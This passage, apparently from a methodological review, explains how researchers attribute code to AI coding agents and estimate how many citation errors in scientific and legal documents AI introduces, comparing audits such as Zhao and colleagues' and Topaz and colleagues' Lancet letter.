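Many studies of AI-written code use pull requests instead of commits, drawing on the data set described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 GitHub repositories, up to August 1, 2025. For 33,596 of them, in projects with more than 100 "stars" (GitHub's version of a bookmark), it also includes the reviews, comments and changed lines. The labels showing which agent wrote each pull request come from traces like those in commits. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) extended the data by using branch names beginning with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", Devin's bot account, and a co-author line for Claude in the description.

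Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with their own count of commits and got almost opposite rankings.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 archive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot (agent version) | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for 87% of the pull requests but only 0.04% of the commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to "squash merging", which combines all the commits of an accepted pull request into one and drops the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly, and according to Robbes and colleagues, its workflow did not include pull requests until late September 2025. For the months that AIDev covers, searching pull requests misses 79% of the repositories in which commits reveal Claude Code. Commits reveal Codex in only 37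 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories. Copilot and Devin, however, are common in both records.

The two records also contain different kinds of work. In AIDev, 43.0% of the agents' pull requests add features, compared with 29.4% of those by people. In commits, however, Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider fix bugs more often than people in the same projects do. To see whether the tools or the records explain this, Khosravani and Mockus looked at Devin, which uses both routes. New features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. They conclude that the way people deploy an agent matters more than which agent it is. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pull requests date from before August 2025 and the commits from December 2025 onwards, and because one pull request for a new feature may contain several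 commits that fix mistakes in it.

Whatever the cause, such a difference can make equally reliable tools appear to fail at different rates. Suppose that 10% of new features later need repair, compared with 4% of all other changes, no matter who wrote them. With Devin's mix of work, 6.7% of its pull requests would need repair but only 5.3% of its commits. A researcher who judged one tool by its pull requests and an equally good one by its commits could therefore find that the first fails 27% more often. Comparisons between AI and people have the same problem. Under the same assumption, 6.6% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev would need repair, compared with 5.8% of people's, only because the agents add more features. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing features with features and fixes with fixes.

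Acceptance rates can also mislead because agents' work becomes public at different stages. Robbes and colleagues cite a website that tracks how many of each agent's pull requests projects accept. In October 2025 the rate was 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. But Codex's users tend to revise its work in private before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot opens a draft and revises it in public. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%, higher than Codex's overall rate.

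The label "human" is also uncertain. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues count a pull request as human if its author is not a bot and it contains none of the agents' traces, so AI code without a trace ends up in the human group. Suppose 8% of AI-written changes fail and 4% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 30% of the "human" group, that group's failure rate would be 5.2%, and the measured gap would shrink from 4 percentage points to 2.8.

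### Comments that admit AI use

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, reduce this problem by taking their human code from before each project's first known use of AI. They find the AI code through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". Searching GitHub for 66 such phrases returned 44,616 files, but many mentioned an AI tool for some other reason, for instance because the program sends requests to ChatGPT. The researchers filtered the files with written rules, had an LLM read the comments in unclear cases, and sorted the rest by hand, which left 19,816 files. When they checked samples of 100, AI had helped write 88 of the files accepted by the rules and 85 of those accepted by the LLM.

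They then worked out which part of the file each comment referred to. A comment above a function (a named block of code for one job) usually describes that function, while one at the top of a file may describe the whole file. In hand checks, the result was right for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. For each piece of AI code, they looked for up to two pieces of human code in the same project and programming language, preferably in a nearby folder and of similar length.

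This careful comparison uses an unusual sample. Most programmers probably do not label AI code in comments, and those who do may also check it more carefully. ChatGPT also dominates the sample, so the findings may not apply to agents that work through commits and pull requests.

### Classifiers for code

When AI code has no label, researchers have to judge the code itself. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier on Python functions. Their human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable coding models existed. They made matching AI examples much as Liang and colleagues did for scientific papers. One LLM described each human function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description.

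Given a random human function and a random AI function from the test set, the classifier scores the AI one higher 96% of the time. Daniotti and colleagues applied it to 31 million functions and corrected the totals for false positives and misses with the same formula used for text. They estimate that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions from US contributors in December 2024. However, the test functions came from the same process as the training functions, and code that a person has revised may be harder to recognise.

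In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined five existing detectors of AI text instead of training a new one. They tested the combination on about 40,000 files written by humans from 2008 to 2010 and an equal number written by 11 LLMs. It correctly identified 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI were written by AI. Since half of the test files were human, these figures imply that it wrongly labelled about 29% of the human files as AI.

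At the error rate found in testing, the detector Wang and colleagues used would label about 29% of purely human files as AI-written, which is too high for their purpose. They report that AI wrote between 25.4% (Java) and 45.4% (TypeScript) of files in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025. Correcting the Java figure with their own error rates gives an impossible share of −7%, so the false-positive rate on modern Java code must differ from the one in the test. They also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. False positives are a more likely explanation than such heavy use of early coding assistants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did no extensive error analysis of the detector.

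Newer classifiers produce far fewer false positives but still miss a lot. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained one version of a small language model on AI code and another on human code. For each *token*, a word or fragment of code, they compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to it:

score = log(probability under the AI version) − log(probability under the human version)

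A file with a high average score is probably AI-written. Variants of the method wrongly flagged 0.55% to 0.81% of 19,445 files from projects created before 2022. But with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the best variant caught only about 48% of the files with AI code. The variants did well when AI had written the whole file and much worse when it had completed or filled in a human-written file, which is how many programmers use it. Much of the evidence came from comments in the code. When the researchers removed them, the basic version caught 21% of AI files, down from 47%.

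Classifiers also perform poorly on code from new sources. The best variant of Xu and colleagues' classifier identified 14.5% of the AI files in a collection compiled by other researchers, and 94% after they retrained it on examples from that collection. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark of two million code samples from 77 models, uses test code that differs from the training code, and the best detector did worse than random guessing. Researchers studying real projects can't retrain a classifier on the projects' unmarked AI code because they have no labelled examples of it.

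Still, classifiers can find AI use that the records don't show. Among projects with at least one AI-attributed commit, Khosravani and Mockus could attribute only 6.7% of the commits in March 2026 to AI, not counting those by ordinary bots. Using a classifier, Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions contributed by Americans more than a year earlier. The two figures count different things, so the difference between them does not measure how much AI use the records miss, but it suggests that they miss a great deal.

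Wrong labels can distort a comparison of failure rates more than missing labels do. Suppose again that 8% of AI-written files fail and 4% of human-written ones do, that AI wrote half of the files, and that a detector as inaccurate as the one in *AI Code in the Wild* labels them. The failure rate would be 6.9% for files labelled AI and 5.1% for files labelled human, a gap of 1.8 percentage points instead of the real 4. Bot accounts and signatures identify fewer AI-written files, but they mislabel far fewer human-written files as AI. They also show which tool was involved and when.

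## How are AI errors separated from the errors people make without AI?

People misspelled case names and cited papers they had not read long before ChatGPT, so an error in an AI-assisted document may not come from AI. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers compare the record with a *counterfactual*, which is what the record would contain if nobody had used AI. They can't observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, and the estimate depends on their assumptions about what people would have done without AI.

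### What would have happened without AI?

Suppose a tenant facing eviction has no lawyer and writes a brief with a chatbot. The brief cites 20 cases, of which three do not exist and two do not support the point. Without the chatbot, the tenant might have written a shorter brief alone, a lawyer might have written it, or the tenant might have filed nothing. With invented numbers, the comparison could look like this:

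| Who writes the brief | Citations | Faulty citations | Error rate | Errors added by using the chatbot instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant with a chatbot | 20 | 5 | 25% | – |
| Tenant alone | 4 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| Lawyer without AI | 20 | 1 | 5% | 4 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 5 |

The tenant's filing with the chatbot contains four more errors than the tenant would have made alone, but the error rate is the same. That rate is five times as high as a lawyer's. If the tenant would otherwise have filed nothing, all five errors are additional, including any the tenant introduced by hand.

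The right comparison depends on the purpose. A firm deciding whether to give its staff an AI tool needs to know how the same staff perform without it. Someone deciding whether a chatbot can replace a lawyer needs to know how often lawyers get citations wrong. A court clerk who has to look up every cited case cares about the total number of citations, so a brief that would not have been written without AI adds to the clerk's work even if its error rate is low.

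Some evidence suggests that AI leads to documents that would not otherwise exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) quotes a federal court's remark that AI increases the "ability to draft voluminous pleadings" of people who go to court without a lawyer. In science, Zhao and colleagues compared authors behind the AI-era excess of unmatched references with similar authors. The first group had published much less before 2023 but had caught up by 2025, so some of their papers might not exist without AI.

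### How often do people misuse real sources?

The most common human error is to cite a real source for something it does not support. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that checked claims in medical texts against the sources they cited. They call these claims quotations, even when they are paraphrases. Of 32,074 claims, an estimated 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. In one serious error, an author wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact immediate memory span, but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. In a minor one, an author wrote "42 patients" where the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The claims date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate showed no trend over that period.

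The 16.9% figure is uncertain because the studies differ so much that, by Baethge and Jergas's calculation, a new one could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The estimate also depends on the denominator. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the rate at 25.4% using 28 studies. Some of those studies reported how many references they had checked but not how many claims, although authors cite the average reference about one and a half times. When Baethge and Jergas allowed for this, the estimate from the same studies fell to 17.0%. A researcher who compared AI-assisted papers with the older figure would be using a human baseline about 50% higher, even though people's behavior was the same.

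Smaller errors are also common. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined citations to twelve famous physics papers for misprints in the volume, page or year. Their figures total 914 misprints in 17,879 citations, or about 5%. One paper, by Kosterlitz and Thouless, had 196 misprinted citations but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. Even if one independent misprint in fifty took that form, it would have appeared only about four times. The better explanation is that authors copied it from one another's reference lists. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that authors copy 70–90% of citations. Of 88 misprints they checked against the original articles, 16 were errors in the citation database and not in the articles.

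Copying makes it less clear what counts as an AI error. If a chatbot invents a reference and ten people copy it by hand, AI wrote only one of the eleven errors. In a comparison with a world without AI, all eleven count as AI errors because none of them would exist in that world.

### How often do people invent sources?

People also cited non-existent sources before LLMs. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "occasionally even imaginary". In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing (2017) describes how the retired statistician Pieter Kroonenberg noticed an odd reference in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. Someone had made up the cited article, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format a reference.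 The journal in the reference did not exist either, yet the index Web of Science listed almost 400 citations of the article, according to Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017).

*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021. Tay, a librarian, suggests that people create such references by mistyping a title, misremembering a paper or merging two similar ones. Google Scholar then adds an entry for a work it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and the next author may take the entry as proof that the work exists. Tay adds that the citing papers come from very poor sources, so even their dates may be wrong.

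These stories show that people can make such errors without AI, but not how often. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a rate in *GhostCite*. They used a program to search for the titles of 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight computer science conferences, then had 16 assistants spend about a month checking by hand the 2,530 it couldn't find. More than half of these were real papers that the program had missed, and another 19% were websites and other non-academic sources. Only 739 were invalid, of which 136 gave wrong details for a real paper and 603 were untraceable. One of the untraceable references, in a paper from the 2022 USENIX Security conference, was to a paper called "Heimdallr" that does not appear in the complete proceedings of the conference cited.

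On average, 0.89% of the papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The earlier rate probably overstates how often people produce such references without ChatGPT, because authors already had it in two of those years. Used without adjustment, the earlier rate would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025.

In law, the evidence consists of single cases and small samples. Liu and colleagues cite *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, in which a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed a made-up citation in December 2009. They describe such fabrications as rare before LLMs but give no rate. They also found human errors by accident while testing AI citation checkers. They took excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021 and inserted false citations into half of them. An AI agent running on GPT-5 flagged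 some passages they had not altered, and when they checked these, they found that some of the original lawyers had made mistakes.

The researchers list 17 clear errors. Seven are misspelled case names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for "Plyler v. Doe". Three have a wrong volume number, two have a wrong page, and five misquote a decision, including one that gives "so theoretical and broad" for "so abstract and sweeping". None of the 17 is an invented case, but the researchers left three other citations unresolved because they could not find the cases or rule out that they exist.

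The seventeen errors can't be converted into an error rate, because the researchers followed up only what the agent had flagged. The briefs are also unusually good, since Liu and colleagues chose appeals courts, where they expected careful citations. That makes these briefs the wrong baseline for one that the tenant might have written alone.

### Why invented and misquoted sources need separate baselines

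*Beyond the Mirage* (2026), a New York State Bar Association article, says invented citations are more likely to come from AI than from a person, but calls lawyers' distortions of case law "nothing new". The measurements fit this view. When a brief cites several cases that do not exist, AI is the most likely explanation, even if no one has admitted using it. Citing a real case for something it does not say is weak evidence of AI, because people often make this error without it.

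Researchers need more data to detect AI's effect on an error that people already make often. Suppose people misrepresent 17% of their sources and AI raises this to 18%. For that rise to be twice its standard error, a researcher would have to check about 11,500 claims by hand from each period, and more if errors cluster within papers. The two samples together would equal over two-thirds of all the claims in Baethge and Jergas's 46 studies. If people almost never invented sources, a one-point rise in invented sources would be obvious in a few thousand references. Counting the two errors together would obscure that rise, because the rate at which people misrepresent sources is high and poorly measured.

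### The excess estimator

When researchers have records from before LLMs, they can use the old error rate as the baseline:

excess errors = (error rate now − pre-LLM rate) × number of items now

Suppose an archive receives 2 million references this year and a search fails to match 12,000 of them, or 0.6%. In 2022 the same search failed for 0.4%. The excess is 0.2% of 2 million, or 4,000 references. The table shows how the excess changes if the true rate without AI is 0.1 percentage points higher or lower than in 2022.

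| Rate this year without AI | Unmatched without AI | Excess | Share of unmatched references due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.4% | 8,000 | 4,000 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 17% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the baseline changes the estimate by half. If the search now failed for 2.6% of references, the excess would be 44,000, and the same error would change it by less than 5%. A wrong baseline therefore distorts the estimate most when the AI effect is small, as does an error in a detector's false-positive rate.

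The last column also gives the probability that a randomly chosen unmatched reference is due to AI. Even with the correct baseline, two of every three unmatched references in this archive are not due to AI, and the estimator cannot identify which ones.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, explain how they applied this method in their audit of scientific papers. They give each reference a 1 if it is unmatched and a 0 if it is matched, then fit the equation

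unmatched = constant + month effect + venue effect + random error

The venue is the journal or conference in which the cited work supposedly appeared. The month effect for November 2022 is set to zero, so each later month's effect is the rise since then among references to the same venues. Multiplying that effect by the month's number of references gives the excess count.

The estimator measures a net effect, so if AI tools also correct some typing errors, the estimate is lower than the number of errors they add. In the invented archive, the estimate would still be 4,000 if AI had added 6,000 bad references and prevented 2,000 human ones.

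It also assumes that people would have produced just as many references without AI. If they would have produced only 1.6 million, the archive would have had 6,400 unmatched references instead of this year's 12,000, so AI would account for 5,600. The additional 1,600 are ordinary errors in papers that nobody would otherwise have written. Choosing to count them is the same as choosing to compare the tenant's brief with no brief at all.

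### What can look like an AI effect

The calculation attributes the whole rise to AI, so anything else that raises the error rate after 2022 will inflate the estimate. Indexing delays could do this, because databases take time to add new works and this year's papers cite more of the newest works than older papers do. Repeating the search a year later would show the effect of these delays, since real works turn up and most invented ones don't. A quicker check is to count only references to works that were already a few years old when cited, but this would miss many AI inventions because they tend to have recent dates. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references, their program failed to verify 28% of those dated 2000 and 99% of those dated 2025.

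Some real works are never added to the database. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, for the cases cited in their old briefs and could not find about 10% of the distinct cases. In their test of AI checkers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of the real citations missing from CourtListener, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Such gaps inflate both the old rate and the new one, but they don't change the excess of the new rate over the old as long as authors keep citing missing works at the same rate.

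The share of references that can't be found may change even if AI adds no errors. Suppose searches fail for 5% of references to obscure journals and 0.3% of all others. If obscure journals' share of references rises from 2% to 4%, the overall failure rate rises from 0.39% to 0.49%, the same tenth of a point that changed the estimate by half. Researchers can check for this by comparing references to the same journals over time, as Zhao and colleagues do with their venue effects. They also noticed that some unmatched references in biomedical papers were to works in non-English journals, and they excluded venues that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This exclusion probably lowers their estimate, because it would also remove invented articles in invented journals.

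Longer reference lists cause a similar problem when researchers count papers instead of references, since each additional reference is another chance of an error. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found in *Testing Our Foundations* that reference lists in computing education papers have grown. Measuring errors per reference removes the problem. Longer lists probably don't explain much of the rise that Xu and colleagues found. If the error rate per reference had stayed constant, lists in 2025 would have had to be about 80% longer than the 2020–2024 average to produce that rise.

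Software can introduce errors that no author made. Denny and colleagues hand-checked 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data file was wrong, often because "et al." had disappeared from the list of authors. If a publisher or researcher changes the program that extracts references, the number of such errors can jump suddenly. Researchers could detect such a jump by running one program on papers from every year, or by running the old and new programs on the same papers.

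Zhao and colleagues ran a related check on 2,201 papers for which they had both the PDF and the bibliography's source file. Of the references found in at least one version, more than 85% were found in both. They call this high consistency, which is fair for most purposes, but the remaining disagreement could be far larger than an excess of a few tenths of a percent. The check is reassuring only if disagreements were about as common in 2025 as in 2021.

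A rise could also come from new authors who would make more mistakes with or without AI. The papers behind the AI-era excess had last authors who had published 27% to 73% less before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers, depending on the archive. Inexperienced authors may be more easily fooled by a chatbot, or they may always have been worse at citing. A researcher can check whether inexperienced authors already had more unmatched references than experienced ones in 2021. If they did, the arrival of more inexperienced authors would raise the overall rate even without AI. Following the same authors from before 2022 to after it would also remove the effect of newcomers.

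Publicity also changes how many errors people notice. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, NYSBA reports, a federal court told all parties to be "diligent in flagging AI misuse" from then on. Reported errors could rise after such an order even if lawyers made no more of them. This affects counts that depend on someone noticing and complaining, but not audits that apply the same search to every year. For court filings, researchers could draw random samples from before and after 2022 and examine every citation in both. An easier check is whether reports of errors that AI seldom makes, such as misspelled names, have also risen. Publicity may also lead authors to check their references more carefully, which would lower the human error rate and make the excess attributed to AI look too small.

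### Choosing a comparison

Researchers can compare a record with its own earlier years without knowing who used AI. They have to assume that, without AI, the error rate would have stayed the same or continued its earlier trend. They can partly test this assumption by repeating the calculation for years before ChatGPT, as Kobak and colleagues did for vocabulary. If the calculation shows an excess in 2021 compared with 2020, something other than AI is affecting the rate. Zhao and colleagues report that their unmatched rates were fairly stable until late 2022, which supports the assumption for the period before ChatGPT but doesn't guarantee that it holds afterwards.

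To build a set of matched controls, the researcher pairs each AI-assisted document with one that shows no sign of AI and resembles it in field, date and perhaps the author's experience. Because the controls come from the same period, changes in databases and software affect both groups. The comparison assumes that both groups would have contained equally many errors without AI. Carelessness is hard to match on, so it may account for some of the AI group's additional errors. Unmarked AI use among the controls, however, shrinks the gap between the groups.

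For each paper with an unmatched reference, Zhao and colleagues picked a paper without one from the same month and field. Because they chose papers by whether each contained a possible error, their comparison can show what kind of author makes such errors, but not how much AI use raises the error rate. To measure that, they would have to choose papers by AI use and then count the errors.

Software researchers can compare AI code with human code from the same project, as Mao and colleagues did using human code from before the project's first known AI use. Comparing code within a project removes differences between projects in language, testing and strictness of review, but not differences between the tasks programmers give to AI and those they do themselves. People have also had more time to find faults in the earlier human code, unless the researchers follow both kinds of code for equally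 long.

A stronger design tracks the error rates of AI users and non-users from before the users adopted AI to afterwards. If the rate rises from 0.5% to 0.9% among users and from 0.4% to 0.5% among non-users, the non-users' rise of 0.1 percentage points is an estimate of the effect of everything that changed for both groups, such as a new parser. Subtracting it from the users' rise of 0.4 points leaves 0.3 points for AI. Users can have a higher error rate to begin with, as long as both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption that researchers call *parallel trends*. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together before adoption, but someone who adopts AI because their workload has just doubled might have become more careless anyway.

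Secret AI use weakens this design as well. If a third of the supposed non-users had also adopted AI, with the same effect, the group's error rate would have risen to 0.6% and the estimate would shrink from 0.3 points to 0.2. The design also requires pre-AI work from everyone in the study. First-time authors and people who would never have gone to court without a chatbot have no such work, so the design can show how AI changes the work of people who were already in the record, but it leaves out the errors of people whom AI brought into it.

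## How many references in scientific papers were invented by AI?

The results of the two largest audits look incompatible. Zhao and colleagues estimate that AI invented about 147,000 references in 2025 alone, across four archives of scientific papers. *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), reports only 4,046 in biomedical papers from more than three years. Each team examined roughly 100 million references, and both covered PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. Most of the gap probably exists because the teams could check different references.

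### How 111 million references became an estimate

Zhao and colleagues collected 2.5 million papers from January 2020 onwards. They came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (mainly social sciences and law) and a random tenth of PubMed Central. The first three archives hold *preprints*, which authors post without waiting for peer review.

According to their supplement, the researchers set aside the 18.2% of references that gave no title. A program then searched for each remaining title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of academic works. It accepted a match if the two titles differed by at most three characters, if they differed by at most a tenth of their combined length, or if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one. A typing error therefore rarely prevents a match. The search found no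 match for 4.9% of references.

Many of the unmatched references were to news stories, reports and other documents that academic catalogues don't cover. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify these and removed them, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. In other cases the software had misread the reference, for example by taking the journal's name for the title. GPT-4o-mini extracted those titles again, and a second search brought the share down to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar. They attributed to AI only the unmatched references in excess of the pre-ChatGPT rate.

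| Archive | Estimated share of references invented by AI, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Almost two-thirds of the 12,738 references come from PubMed Central. At a rate of 0.27%, that count implies about 3 million references in total a month, so it must cover the whole archive rather than the sample. SSRN has by far the highest rate but a low count, and together they imply only about 40,000 references in total that month. SSRN's monthly average since 2020, before any exclusions, is about ten times that, so the rate may not be typical of its papers.

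The total for 2025, 146,932, is partly a forecast. The monthly estimates stop in August, and Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to project the rest of the year. Four more months at August's level would add about 51,000 references, so at least a third of the total is projected. The researchers call the total conservative because their matching rules are lenient, which is a fair reason for the months they measured but not for the forecast.

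To test the estimates, eight students searched the web, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each archive. Some of these references should be real. In all four archives, the share the students judged non-existent agreed with the predicted share. With only 100 references per archive, the margin of error is up to ten percentage points, so this check could miss a modest error but not a large one.

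### Is AI responsible for the increase?

The unmatched rate began to rise in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. That delay counts slightly against the AI explanation, because researchers were already using LLMs for writing in early 2023. Slow journal publication can't explain the delay, since preprints show it too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to take references from AI in large numbers only when tools for searching the literature appeared. This is plausible but untested, and a tool that can search should invent fewer references than one that can't.

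Rates of invented references are highest in computer science and the social sciences, where AI-assisted writing is common. Zhao and colleagues also used the detector Pangram to score a sample of arXiv abstracts for AI writing. Subfields with more AI writing had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, so AI writing accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. A second detection method gave a correlation of 0.36. Individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, but this may be because careless authors use AI more and check their references less.

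The names in the references are better evidence. If the increase came from mistyped titles, the references would still name the real authors. If it came from gaps in the databases, they would tend to name obscure authors, whose work databases are most likely to miss. But the authors named in the excess references were 22.2% less likely to match a known researcher, and those who did match had published 68.8% more papers than authors named in comparable genuine references. That looks like a system combining invented names with famous ones. People who fabricate papers for money could produce the same pattern, but it's hard to see why they would have become so much more active in four archives at once without AI.

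### Most invented references get past moderators and reviewers

The number of papers with mostly unmatched references barely grew, so Zhao and colleagues reject the explanation that a few authors who let AI write whole bibliographies caused the increase. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a small proportion unmatched, up to 10%, rose by 3.6 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 0.02 and 1.4 points.

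This means the invented references don't all come from a few wholly fabricated bibliographies, but they may still cluster in some papers. A paper with five invented references out of 60 would still fall in the group with up to 10% invented. Smaller audits suggest that invented references cluster. Denny and colleagues found 30 in 14 computing education papers, including seven in one paper.

ArXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the archive, often from the title and abstract, and do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that the moderators had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of invented references were in accepted submissions, because moderators accept most submissions. If rejected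 submissions contained about 6% of all references, they would contain only about 21% of the invented ones, even at 4.5 times the rate.

Peer review removes few of the invented references from papers that journals publish. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This figure excludes papers that journals rejected. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with an unmatched reference, only 3,992 had appeared in a journal or conference by December 2025, though many of the others may have been too recent. The tenth of journals with the greatest impact had markedly lower rates of invented references and the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones, but between them the rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

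Conferences can catch more invented references by checking for them after review. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that final checks for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers. The organisers then rejected papers for this reason, although reviewers had judged them worthy of acceptance.

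### Why the Lancet audit found so few

Topaz and colleagues examined 2.47 million papers that entered PubMed Central's open collection between January 2023 and February 18, 2026. For each reference with a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed index assigns to an article, they compared the reference with the article listed under that number. Software removed mismatches caused by parsing errors, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, set aside references whose titles were only shortened or garbled versions of real ones. The researchers then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classified a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work.

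The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The average number of fabricated references in each affected paper also rose, from about 1.1 in 2023 to 1.6 in early 2026 (calculated by dividing fabricated references per 10,000 papers by affected papers per 10,000).

Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked an average of 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of those references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive a few months earlier is 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

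Checking only references with a PubMed identifier could account for nearly all of this. According to the letter, 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references had one, and the researchers excluded the remaining 23%. (Badalova and Mayr's comparison of the two audits says the checked references had either a PubMed identifier or a DOI, another kind of identifier, but the letter mentions only PubMed identifiers.) Practical Neurology lists the exclusion among the audit's limitations.

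An article that never existed has no PubMed identifier of its own. Authors rarely type these identifiers into a reference list; publishers' software usually adds them after finding the article in PubMed. An invented reference therefore normally has no identifier and falls into the excluded group. Topaz and colleagues could catch it only if it had another article's identifier, for instance because the software matched it to a real article with a similar title.

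The letter describes the excluded references as mostly websites, books and other works that PubMed does not index, but that group could still contain many invented references. If 0.27% of all references are invented and every one of them is in the excluded 23%, they make up only 1.2% of that group. Counting how many of Zhao and colleagues' unmatched references have a PubMed identifier would test this directly.

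Other differences probably matter less. In a blind check of 500 entries, three reviewers found that 91% of the references Topaz and colleagues' system classified as fabricated really were. But they could not tell from this check how many fabrications the system had missed. It may have missed some because Google Scholar lists some non-existent works.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high, but not by a factor of 20. If it were, the students would have found hardly any invented references among the 100 they checked from PubMed Central. The higher figure is a better estimate of how common invented references are in biomedical papers than Topaz and colleagues' count, which is a partial list of specific cases.

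The two audits agree much better on the trend. Topaz's group also dates the sharpest increase to mid-2024, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Their audit begins just after ChatGPT's release, so it has no pre-LLM baseline, and they do not claim to know what caused the fabrications. But papers with fabricated references were ten times as common by early 2026 as in 2023, so even if AI caused none of the 2023 cases, that background rate would explain only about a tenth of the 2026 cases.

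### Checking references one at a time

Neither large audit had people check every suspicious reference. Smaller audits did, and most of the references their programs flagged were real.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited all 17,842 papers from six conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. A program checked mainly references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference. In 2,950 papers, it flagged at least one reference whose title it could not find. The researchers then searched for the flagged works by hand, stopping at the first confirmed invention in each paper. They counted a reference as invented if they found no such work, or if a similar work existed but at least two key details, such as the title and authors, were wrong.

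They confirmed invented references in 295 papers, so nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms. But while only 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained an invented one, 77% of papers with four or more did. The share of all papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at the last conference of that year.

Denny and colleagues applied a stricter definition to 113,588 references in computing education papers published from 2021 to April 2026. A reference met it only if repeated searches found no valid record of the work as cited and the reference contained demonstrably false information, such as a page range that does not exist. Of 464 candidates, 30 met this definition, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's largest conference, the number of these references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had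 at least one.

This count is probably far too low. The researchers' program failed to match 73,968 references to a record in the publisher's library, usually because the work came from another publisher. The researchers followed up only the 904 that appeared to cite a computing education venue, so they would have missed an invented psychology article.

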